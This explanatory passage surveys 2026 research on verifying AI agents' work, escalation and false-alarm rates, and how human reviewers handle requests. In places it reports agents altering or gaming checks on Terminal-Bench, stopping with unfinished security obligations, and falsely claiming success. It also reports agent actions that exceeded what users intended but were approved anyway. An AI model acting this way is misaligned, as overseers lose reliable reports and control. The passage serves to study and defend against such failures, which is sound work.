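In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these duties "obligations", or safety-critical actions the agent still has to perform. In one of their examples, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The new feature's tests passed and the agent stopped. But it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so somebody with an old session cookie could still get in.

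SusVibes is a benchmark that tests software changes for both function and security. Among GLM-5.3's runs that passed the functional tests, 56.9% had a security failure that involved an unfulfilled obligation, and 30.0% had one that involved a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. Another model assigned the causes, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a check that tested only whether the new feature worked would have passed all of these runs.

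Models are not yet good at finding what an agent has left undone. Feng and colleagues collected 240 recorded coding runs, half of which had unfulfilled obligations (2.8 on average), and asked 14 models to list those obligations. The best model found 49% of them, and no model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the runs that had any.

Averaged over five models, the share found fell from 43% when the earliest obligation arose at most four actions before the end of the run to 25% when it arose more than 16 actions before. This is a reason to record an obligation as soon as it arises. If an agent decrypts a backup into a temporary file, the harness can immediately add "delete this file" to a list of pending obligations, and an ordinary program can check at the end whether the file is gone.

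A trained model can help find obligations that no rule covers. ObligationGuard, a small model trained on 40,000 synthetic runs, found 58% of the obligations and listed all of them in 22% of the runs that had any, but it also reported obligations in 11% of the runs that had none. When it reviewed a coding agent's work the first time the agent tried to stop, the share of tasks completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

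A state diff catches some omissions even if nobody has listed what the agent must do. For example, if the agent forgot to delete a temporary file, the diff would show an added file that no assertion permits. But a missing session check adds nothing to the state, so someone would have to think of testing an expired cookie to find it.

Even a written condition misses an error if nothing tests the condition. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects in benchmark tools, their checker missed 33 of the defects they scored. In 29 of the 33, a clause covered the defect, but none of the test calls exposed it. A condition such as "a suspended line gets no data" can look reliable for months if no agent tries to add data to a suspended line.

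### The wrong goal

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp wanted a new lamp for a party on Saturday. The agent refunds $40 and all four lines of the refund check hold, but the customer still has no lamp for the party. Reading the state more carefully won't catch this error, because the postcondition specifies a refund instead of a replacement. The agent should have asked what the customer wanted before issuing the refund.

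*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. The researchers created three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks in software engineering and database querying. About 42% of the gaps were missing facts, such as the time limit for a "quick" pit stop in a question about motor racing. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions. The agent could ask a simulated human for help, but received the missing information only if a question targeted one of the gaps.

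The benchmark scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant and resolve four gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The measure penalizes agents that ask about everything as well as those that never ask, but it doesn't account for how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

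In April 2026, models did badly. The table shows the share of tasks that each completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
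| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is so large partly because the agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps, and each task had about four. If the gaps were independent, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and would do so at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks. This is close to the 39.3% it completed, which suggests that the questions it didn't ask explain most of its failures.

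Newer models score much higher on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard with 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.3. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts. Missing information remains a problem even for models that rarely fail fully specified tasks. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of ordinary software tasks, but at 57.0 on HiL-Bench. The two tests used different harnesses and tasks, so the need to ask may not explain the whole difference.

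Developers can also train models to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

The best time for an agent to ask a question is after it has read what it needs and before it changes anything. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but 11% when it had only the task description, so an agent that must ask all its questions at the start will miss most of the gaps. In the shop, the agent would look up the order and the returns policy, notice that the customer may choose between a refund and a replacement, and ask which one the customer wants. The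 harness can support this by leaving the lookup tools open and blocking the refund tool until the customer has answered.

### Effects out of reach or after the check

The shop's database may show that an email went out, but not that the customer read it and threw the lamp away. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a job offer before the approval process has finished. If the company then denies approval, it can correct its own records, and a check of those records will pass even though the candidate may already have resigned from another job. The paper uses "phantom compensation" for cases in which the system reverses an action but a consequence outside its reach remains.

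Other effects happen after the check has run. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent changes an invoice from "pending" to "paid", and the saved change can set off further work, such as reconciling the accounts, after the agent has finished. In the shop, a correct refund might cause a nightly job to put the broken lamp back in stock. A check right after the refund would pass, so the harness should run another check after the nightly jobs.

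The order of actions can prevent some of this harm. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classifies a call as reversible if the harness alone can restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot. It holds reversible changes in a buffer until the operation has succeeded, and sends irreversible ones, such as emails, through a separate process. *Cordon* can hold back messages and other external effects until the harness releases them. But holding the customer's email until the refund check passes doesn't protect the refund itself if the payment company sends the money at once.

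*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each effect that has already left the system to the records that justified it. If the shop later finds that it stored the wrong price for the lamp, it can list every refund that relied on that price. Such designs are still rare. Only 27 of the 435 works the paper surveyed included any way to roll back changes. The shop will often learn how people reacted only when they complain, so a new message about a refunded order should reopen the case.

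### Checks within the agent's reach

An agent may also satisfy or alter the check instead of doing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, 0% to 13% of the runs it compared on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, contained violations. The agent must therefore not have write access to the check, its expected values, or the snapshots and logs the check reads. That protection wouldn't have stopped the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld, because the agents in those runs never touched the tests.

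## Escalation rates and false alarms

The agent's failure rate and the check's miss and false alarm rates determine how many requests the shop's managers receive and how many are justified.

### From error rates to requests

Let f be the share of runs in which the agent fails. Let s be the check's sensitivity, which is one minus its miss rate, and let a be its false alarm rate. If the harness asks a person after every failed check, the escalation rate per run is

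escalation rate = f × s + (1 − f) × a

Here f × s is the share of runs with a justified request and (1 − f) × a is the share with a false alarm. The share of requests that are justified is therefore

justified share = f × s / (f × s + (1 − f) × a)

Agents failed in 17.5% of the tau2-bench runs that Advani analyzed. The table compares them with a better agent that fails 2% of the time. In both cases, the check catches 90% of failures and rejects 5% of correct runs.

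| Per 10,000 runs | Agent fails 17.5% | Agent fails 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 1,750 | 200 |
| Justified requests | 1,575 | 180 |
| False alarms | 413 | 490 |
| All requests | 1,988 (19.9%) | 670 (6.7%) |
| Justified share | 79% | 27% |
| Failures the check misses | 175 | 20 |

The better agent causes only a third as many requests, but nearly three quarters of them are false alarms, even though the check hasn't changed. The number of false alarms rises slightly because the check has more correct runs to reject. If the agent never failed, the harness would still escalate 5% of runs.

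For a reliable agent, reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than increasing sensitivity. For the agent that fails 2% of the time, a check that caught every failure would raise the justified share only from 27% to 29%. To reach 80% without changing the sensitivity, the shop would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

One way to reduce false alarms is to read the state again before asking a human. Suppose four out of five false alarms come from refunds that appear in the database a few seconds late. If a second read clears those, the false alarm rate falls to 1%. The harness then escalates 2.8% of runs, and 65% of those escalations are justified.

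The formula leaves out unknown verdicts, which can add many requests for human review. VeriCUA, the verifier for computer and phone tasks, left 18% to 30% of runs undecided. A company that sent all of these to a person would have a high escalation rate even if the verifier never rejected a correct run.

### How false alarms add up over a run

These rates apply to whole runs, but a harness may check the state after every action. If a correct run has n checks, each with a false alarm rate of a, and their errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

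1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, 18% of correct runs with 20 checks will have at least one false alarm, as will 63% of those with 100 checks. To keep the rate for the whole run at 5%, the rate per check could be only 0.26% with 20 checks, or 0.05% with 100. A published false alarm rate therefore means little unless readers know whether it is per action or per run.

Checks aren't independent when they share a source of error. If all 20 checks read from a copy of the database that is out of date in 1% of runs, they might all fail in those runs and no others, so only 1% of correct runs would have a false alarm. However the errors are related, the share of correct runs with a false alarm can't exceed n × a, the number of checks times each check's false alarm rate, which is 20% here.

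Some errors are systematic. For example, an incomplete list of permitted changes can make a check reject every correct refund. The shop should measure each check's error rate separately, because an average of 1% across all its checks could hide one that is wrong every time.

### Limiting false alarms for the whole run

A developer can also set the limit for the run as a whole. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, do this for verifiers that give the agent's work a score after every step. E-valuator converts those scores into a measure of suspicion, M_t, where t is the number of the step. It raises an alarm as soon as M_t exceeds a threshold c. For runs that will end correctly, the aim is

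Pr(M_t > c at any step t) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate for a run, such as 5%. A run exceeds the threshold at some step only if its highest value does, so the method needs just one number from each past run:

1. Collect runs that ended correctly and record the highest value of M_t in each.
2. Sort these values.
3. Choose a threshold that few of them exceed, with a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative by chance.

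With 200 correct runs, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence that the limit will hold, the threshold is the fifth-highest value. Only four of the 200 runs exceed it. That is 2%, so the margin is fairly large. The number of correct runs, n, also has a minimum:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted probability that the sample sets the threshold too low. If δ is 5%, the developer needs at least 59 correct runs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

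The scores within a run don't have to be independent. If one slow database tends to make several steps look suspicious, the past runs already include that pattern. But new runs must resemble the past ones, so the shop would have to set the threshold again after replacing its refund tool or changing its returns policy.

The limit holds for any measure of suspicion, but some measures reveal failures sooner. Sadhuka and colleagues use a ratio:

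M_t = p(scores so far, if the run will fail) / p(scores so far, if it will succeed)

A value of 10 means that this sequence of scores is ten times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold of 1 / α without any past runs. For a 5% limit, the threshold would be 20, no matter how long the run lasted. But E-valuator has to estimate the ratio from past runs with a simple statistical model, so it sets the threshold from the sorted values instead.

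Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents. It controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the verifier's scores alone. It can also save money by stopping bad runs early. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover misses, so a poor verifier could stay within the 5% limit and still overlook most failures. The method also suits a judge model's scores better than the refund check, because each line of the refund check either holds or fails and there is no threshold to raise. If such a check fails too often on correct runs, the developer has to correct the condition or improve how the harness reads the state.

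### A verifier that read only the conversation

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured both kinds of error for a completion verifier on tau2-bench. Their main test covered 229 retail runs by six models. When a conversation ended normally, the agent's own model also served as the verifier. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether the task was complete.

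The verifier had no access to the database, so it was a judge model rather than a state check. It also ran after the agent had finished, so if the agent had refunded the wrong item, a rejection could only stop the company from treating the task as done.

| | Retail | Airline (pilot) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs rejected | 83 of 137 (61%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Correct runs rejected | 16 of 92 (17%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
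| Share of all runs rejected | 43% | 55% |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 84% | 78% |

If a company sent every rejected run to a person, it would escalate 43% of the retail runs. Zhang and colleagues didn't follow up on the rejected runs, so the study doesn't show how many a person could have fixed.

A false pass is a run that was wrong, ended normally and was not rejected. The verifier reduced false passes from 57.2% of retail runs to 21.0%, but it also rejected 16 correct runs.

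The share of rejections that were justified is high (84%) mainly because 60% of the runs were wrong. The table applies the verifier's two error rates to agents that fail less often. This assumes that the rates stay the same, but they might differ with other models and tasks.

| Agent's failure rate | Runs rejected | Justified share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the study) | 43% | 84% |
| 17.5% | 25% | 42% |
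| 2% | 18% | 7% |

This verifier also seems to separate right from wrong runs better than the judge models that Advani tested. Its error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72, while the judge models reached 0.65 at most. The high failure rate doesn't explain this difference, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are.

The retail runs were probably easier to judge. Advani's judges saw only runs in which the agent claimed success, and had to tell the false claims from the true ones. Zhang and colleagues counted any normal ending as a claim of completion, so their wrong runs could include some in which the agent said it couldn't help. A judge can recognize those from the last few messages. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, the verifier is less useful against the confident false reports that a shop most needs to catch.

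### When a check pays for itself

Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the value that a check, or any other addition to the harness, brings per run:

net value = V × ΔP + L × ΔFP − ΔC

V is the value of a successful run and ΔP is the increase in the success rate. L is the loss from a false pass, ΔFP is the reduction in the false pass rate, and ΔC is the extra cost of running the models. This verifier runs only after the outcome is fixed, so it can't make the agent more successful. With ΔP at zero, it pays for itself if

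L > ΔC / ΔFP

On tasks that change data, the verifier added $0.0079 per run and reduced false passes by 48.4 percentage points, averaged over the six models. By this measure, the verifier saves money if a false pass costs two cents or more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their costs don't include human review or the harm from withholding correct results.

Human review changes the answer completely. If the escalation rate is r and each request takes c dollars of a person's time, the condition becomes

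L > (ΔC + r × c) / ΔFP

The table compares the conversation verifier with the state check from the start of this section, which catches 90% of failures and rejects 5% of correct runs. It uses the earlier figure of $6 for a manager's time.

| Agent's failure rate | Break-even loss, conversation verifier | Break-even loss, state check |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | $14 | $8 |
| 2% | $91 | $22 |

For a $40 refund, the state check is worth having with either agent, but the conversation verifier only with the less reliable one. These figures assume the manager spots every error and can undo all the damage. If the shop can recover only half of a wrong refund, the break-even losses double.

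A company can also reduce requests by making the agent fail less often. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave agents a prewritten plan for each retail task. The plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points compared with scrambled text of the same length, although the 90% interval runs from 1.2 to 13.4 points.

They then compared the value of planning and verification on tasks that change data. If a false pass cost $2, the plan was worth $1.97 per run and the verifier $1.53. If it cost $200, the plan was worth $35 and the verifier $97. These values leave out the cost of writing the plans and of human review, so they overstate the value of both methods.

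### When a lookup finds nothing

Many false alarms come from treating "not found" as proof that something doesn't exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this problem in software that looks for invented references in scientific papers. Like line 1 of the refund check, this software has to establish whether a record exists. The benchmark contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are real and the rest are invented or altered.

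Language models that could make up to five lookups per reference caught at least 97% of the false references but also flagged 43% to 48% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.7% of the real references from memory and 43.1% with a lookup tool. Lookups made less difference for GPT-5.1, which already flagged 41.1% of the real references without them.

Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Each database covers only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from one of them. Suppose each of three databases lacks 15% of real papers, independently of the others. A checker that flags any paper missing from at least one database would flag 39% of real papers, compared with 0.3% for a checker that flags only papers missing from all three.

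Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if no database contains it or a database contradicts its details. If only some databases lack it, the verdict should be "uncertain". They tested a two-stage checker in which an ordinary program compares each reference with the databases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second stage, the checker flagged 99.0% of false references and 3.7% of real ones, counting every reference that neither stage could resolve as flagged. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound on performance.

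The difference matters most when false references are rare. If 2% of references were false, the one-stage Sonnet checker would flag 44% of all references, and fewer than one in 20 of those flags would be correct. The two-stage checker would flag 5.6%, and about one in three flags would be correct. A shop could do the same by looking for a missing refund in both its own database and the payment company's records.

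A model's false alarm rate can also change when the developer hasn't changed anything. Without lookups, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Kim and colleagues attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted service. In another test, rewording the prompt changed models' false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. A shop that uses a judge model should measure its false alarm rate regularly, because a rise like Opus 4.7's would roughly double the number of needless requests to a human.

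### Failed reads and the choice of the next one

HALLMARK's lookups mostly worked and returned no match. A lookup that fails with an error should leave the verdict unknown, as in Song's method. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a system that investigates security alerts and follows the same rule. Its controller, an ordinary program, reads logs and settings to find the cause of an alert. If a read returns a temporary error, the controller only records the error and may try again.

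In one version of the test environment, 15% of reads failed temporarily. If a shop's reads failed that often and its harness counted each failure as "no refund", 15% of correct refunds would cause a false alarm. If the harness tried each read up to three times, only about 0.3% would still fail, as long as the failures were independent. They would not be independent during an outage, when every attempt would fail.

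HESP also stops counting earlier observations as evidence when the situation changes, though it keeps them in the record. The controller accepts a conclusion only if its estimated probability is at least 80% and at least one current observation supports it.

If the answer is still unknown, the controller chooses what to read next. It calculates how much each read would reduce the uncertainty on average, divides this by the resources the read takes, and picks the read with the highest result. In one example, an alert about failed logins had nine possible causes, each with a probability of about 11%. The controller read the source addresses and the access pattern. Both looked normal, which left three main candidates at about 33% each. It then read the settings of an administration page and found that anyone could open it without logging in, which raised the probability of that cause to 97%.

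Reading the payment company's records once may be more useful to the shop than reading the same slow copy of the database five times. Checking the right source can settle a case that would otherwise go to a manager.

The controller helped small models finish simulated investigations. Qwen2.5-7B reached a verified conclusion in 12.5% of cases on its own and in all of them with HESP. Llama-3.1-8B never finished an investigation on its own, but letting the controller stop the investigation raised its completion rate to 91.7%. These gains come from choosing reads and deciding when to stop, so they don't show how many false alarms the rule about failed reads prevents.

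An escalation rate can also be low because the model is missing real attacks. Liu and Wang found that without HESP's record of competing explanations, Qwen2.5-32B dismissed as harmless 25% of the incidents that needed a response, and Qwen2.5-72B dismissed 37%.

### Escalation rates in working systems

Companies have published some figures from real use, but the figures measure different things. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial work-order system with 85 tools for agents and reports an average escalation rate of 18.3% for calls that change data. The system decided which calls to escalate by applying risk rules before running them. For example, a call's risk level rose if it affected more than ten records or couldn't be undone.

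Only calls with a high or critical risk level had to wait for approval, so the share that reached a person may have been lower than 18.3%. Over four weeks, the system handled 1,247 calls that changed data and escalated 23 of them unnecessarily. Pan and Hou describe this as a false positive rate below 2%, calculated as a share of all 1,247 calls. If the 18.3% applies to the same calls, the system escalated about 228 of them, and about one in ten of those escalations was unnecessary.

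Thirteen of the 85 tools can also read the state again after an action and compare it with what the agent intended. If the two don't match, the agent receives suggestions for recovery. Pan and Hou don't report how often mismatches occurred or how many were passed to a person.

In a test of the whole design on 50 tasks, agents needed human help in 11 with conventional tools and in 3 with the redesigned ones. But the redesigned tools also helped agents find the right records and previewed changes before making them, so the reduction can't be credited to the state checks.

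The software company Zafin counts interventions per request instead of the share of runs that reach a person. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, studied 49 requests for changes to two of Zafin's banking products. People intervened 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of two. An intervention was any time a person had to steer, correct or clarify the work, which could mean answering an agent's question about an ambiguous request even if nothing had gone wrong.

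The largest of these datasets comes from Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026), which covers companies that use Salesforce's agent software. AI customer service agents passed 32% of conversations to human staff, and this rate held steady as the number of conversations grew. Salesforce doesn't state what triggered the transfers, and some customers may have asked for a person. The data include only companies that used agents every month from February 2025 to April 2026, so they leave out companies that gave up on their agents, perhaps because too many conversations still needed a person.

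None of these figures isolates escalations caused by failed state checks. To measure these escalations and the share that were justified, a company would have to record what triggered each one and whether the person who reviewed it found a real error.

Estimating the check's sensitivity takes more work because someone also has to review runs that passed. In the example with a 17.5% failure rate, about 2.2% of the runs that pass are wrong, so a manager who reviewed 500 of them at random would find about 11 errors. With the agent that fails 2% of the time, the same review would find only about one error, too few for a useful estimate, so the shop would have to rely on testing the check with altered copies of correct results.

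## What the person does with an escalation

Asking a manager is worthwhile only if the manager makes fewer mistakes than the automatic steps would. The earlier cost comparison assumed a manager who gets 5% of cases wrong, but in experiments where people reviewed agents' work, they made far more mistakes than that.

### Passing checks and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the tests didn't catch. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

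Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant ran the tests and, when they passed, "assumed the solution was correct".

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the required tests, but often nothing that could reveal the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, understood it in 30 and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

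A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the difference suggestive. Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one.

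An escalation is a visible failure, so the manager will probably look closely at the condition that failed. The conditions that passed are a greater risk. If the message lists lines 1 to 3 of the refund check as passed, the manager may assume everything about the payment is right. The message should also list what the harness couldn't read.

Silent defects can also go unnoticed in the audit of passed runs. In the earlier example, 500 passed runs contained about 11 errors. A manager who caught only 39% of them, as these participants did, would find about four, so the shop would overestimate how well its check works.

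### Help at the right moment

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of human participation on the same coding and research tasks. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the human, so the results may not carry over to real people.

- **Full automation:** the agent worked alone.
- **Equal partnership:** the agent could ask questions, get feedback and request approval, and the simulated person mostly responded.
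- **Agent-assisted:** the simulated person also volunteered prepared information at a fixed turn, whether or not the agent needed it then.

The table shows how many tasks each increase in participation rescued and how many it turned from successes into failures. The first row is calculated from the published success and rescue rates.

| Change | Coding: rescued / harmed | Research: rescued / harmed |
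|---|---|---|
| Full automation to equal partnership | 24 / 9 | 17 / 1 |
| Equal partnership to agent-assisted | 19 / 6 | 8 / 7 |

Unrequested information therefore rescued 27 tasks and harmed 13. A judge model attributed seven of the 13 failures to premature intervention, mostly in research, and six to redundant or distracting input, mostly in coding. It attributed none to an unrelated mistake by the agent, which is a little surprising because each task ran only once per condition, so some results may have changed by chance.

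The harness has a better reason to involve a person after a failed check than at a fixed turn, so premature help should be less common. But help can still distract the agent. If the agent needs to know which item to refund, a manager who pastes in the whole returns policy may confuse it.

The agent must also be able to use the help. Averaged over six domains, equal partnership led to success on 28.1% of the tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed alone, but only 0.5% of those that Llama-3.1-8B had failed. What the person is allowed to do also matters. On tasks with actions that needed permission, GPT-4.1 avoided unauthorized actions 51% of the time when the simulated person could only answer questions, and 100% of the time when the person could approve or block actions.

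An agent can often finish the job when the help is correct. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks with obstacles they couldn't remove, such as a read-only folder. In one experiment with a small Qwen model, a program removed the obstacle whenever the agent asked for help. With reminders from the harness, the agent asked in 42.5% of runs and completed the repair in 21.8% of all runs. About half of its requests therefore led to a repair, close to its 50% success rate on tasks with no obstacle. Unlike the program, a real person would sometimes remove the wrong obstacle or reply too late.

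### When people step in unasked

People also interrupt agents that haven't asked for help. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people each completing 20 web tasks with an agent in their browser. Participants could pause the agent or take over at any time. They performed an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps per task on the ten tasks that everyone received, and 0.9 out of 7.0 on tasks they chose themselves.

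Some people almost never intervened. A second group stepped in rarely and late, then finished the task themselves. A third often took over, alternating with the agent, and a fourth made short corrections earlier in the task and then returned control.

Guo and colleagues describe why people intervened but don't count the cases for each reason, so the share of interventions that a state check would have flagged is unknown. The last column of the table is a judgment about each reason.

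| Reason for stepping in | Example | Would a state check flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or premature action | The agent sets a location filter before it finishes the product search | Only if a condition covers the filter |
| Agent stuck | It repeats an invalid action | Yes, if the expected change never appears |
| Missed requirement | It ignores a $100 limit for shoes | Yes, if the check includes the limit |
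| Unstated preference | The user wanted a particular brand of toothpaste | No |
| Difficult page | It can't operate a drop-down menu | Usually, because the selection is missing |
| Fear of an irreversible mistake | The user stops the agent in advance | No, because nothing has happened yet |

State checks would therefore suit interventions that correct errors, but not those in which people express a new wish or prevent an action. Many of the tasks also involved only looking up information, which should not change any stored record, so a check would have to test the page or the answer.

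Predicting these moments with a model is hard. The best model that Guo and colleagues trained detected 22% of the steps where people intervened, and half of its alarms were wrong. Users still rated an agent that used such predictions 36.8% more useful than the earlier version, although only 16 people rated it and most of them hadn't used the earlier version.

### What frequent false alarms do to attention

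If most requests turn out to be false alarms, a manager has good reason to spend less time on the next one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, where each request uses some of it and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified this approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

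Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

People can also approve bad actions without being tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote their own rules for when an agent should ask. The agent carried out 148 actions that went too far, and the participants had approved 133 of them. A long record of approvals is therefore a poor reason to relax a check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly notes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

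One needless request hardly bothers people. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated 23 kinds of agent failure, and unnecessary requests were among the least serious, at 1.9 out of 5. But the participants rated single scenarios, so the ratings don't measure the fatigue that builds up over many requests.

Fatigue can remove the benefit of asking. In the earlier example, where the next automatic step went wrong 10% of the time, asking the manager was worth the cost when the possible loss was above $120. If fatigue raises the manager's error rate from 5% to 8%, that threshold rises to $300, and at 10% asking is never worth the cost.

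Having too few alarms can also be a problem. Dissanayake and colleagues summarize older research on automation, which found that people monitor reliable systems less closely and become less able to intervene when those systems fail. Reducing false alarms is still the best first step, but the shop should also test its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether people catch them, and rotating people between tasks. For example, the shop could occasionally add a copy of an order with a deliberately wrong refund to the manager's queue. These tests also take up the manager's attention, so the shop should use few of them.

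### What the message should contain

The content of a request can strongly affect the person's decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attachment contained raw invoice rows. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

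| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

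Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, since the 95% interval ranges from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. People also refused slightly more legitimate actions as the requests became more detailed. They saw these requests before an action, with no warning that anything was wrong, so a manager who is told that a check failed may do better.

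An agent that writes its own request may leave out what it has already done. Chen and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rate 3,149 help requests from coding agents. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely. It rated 74.1% of the requests sufficient. The judge couldn't see which model had written each request, but it gave its own requests the highest rating, so the ratings may be somewhat biased.

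The harness should therefore fill in the facts from its own records. Suppose the refund tool has recorded the lamp refund against the kettle. The manager could receive this message:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer's request | "My lamp arrived broken. Please refund it." |
| Problem | The customer has received $40, but our records show a refund for the kettle. We might pay for the lamp again by mistake. |
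| Action | Refund the lamp on order 1182, $40 |
| Expected state | One $40 refund for the lamp; kettle still paid for |
| Actual state at 10:44 | One $40 refund for the kettle; none for the lamp |
| Couldn't read | The kettle's warranty, because the lookup timed out |
| Already changed | $40 has left our account. The ticket is open, and the customer has had no email. |
| Already tried | The first call timed out. Three reads found no refund, so the harness sent the request once more with the same key. |
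| Choices | A: Correct the item on the refund record. No money moves, and you can undo this. B: Reverse the payment and issue a new refund. C: Take over the case. The agent suggests A. |
| If nobody answers | The refund and email tools stay blocked. A second manager gets this request at 12:45. |

The message begins with the customer's words and the consequence, so the manager doesn't have to work out the problem from a log. It labels the agent's preference as a suggestion, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The guide also recommends saving the agent's full state with the request, so the agent can resume where it stopped once it gets an answer.

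In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a support agent is unsure about a cancellation because the customer has two active orders. The agent asks a person to choose from fixed options and uses a default answer if nobody replies in time. The right default depends on the question. For a refund that has already gone wrong, the default should not move any more money.

Sending the full conversation does not ensure that the person taking over understands the problem. Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom and Salesforce all pass along a conversation history or summary, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) finds no evidence that they test whether the person has understood it. To check this, a shop could ask the manager to select which condition failed before choosing a remedy, at least for large refunds.

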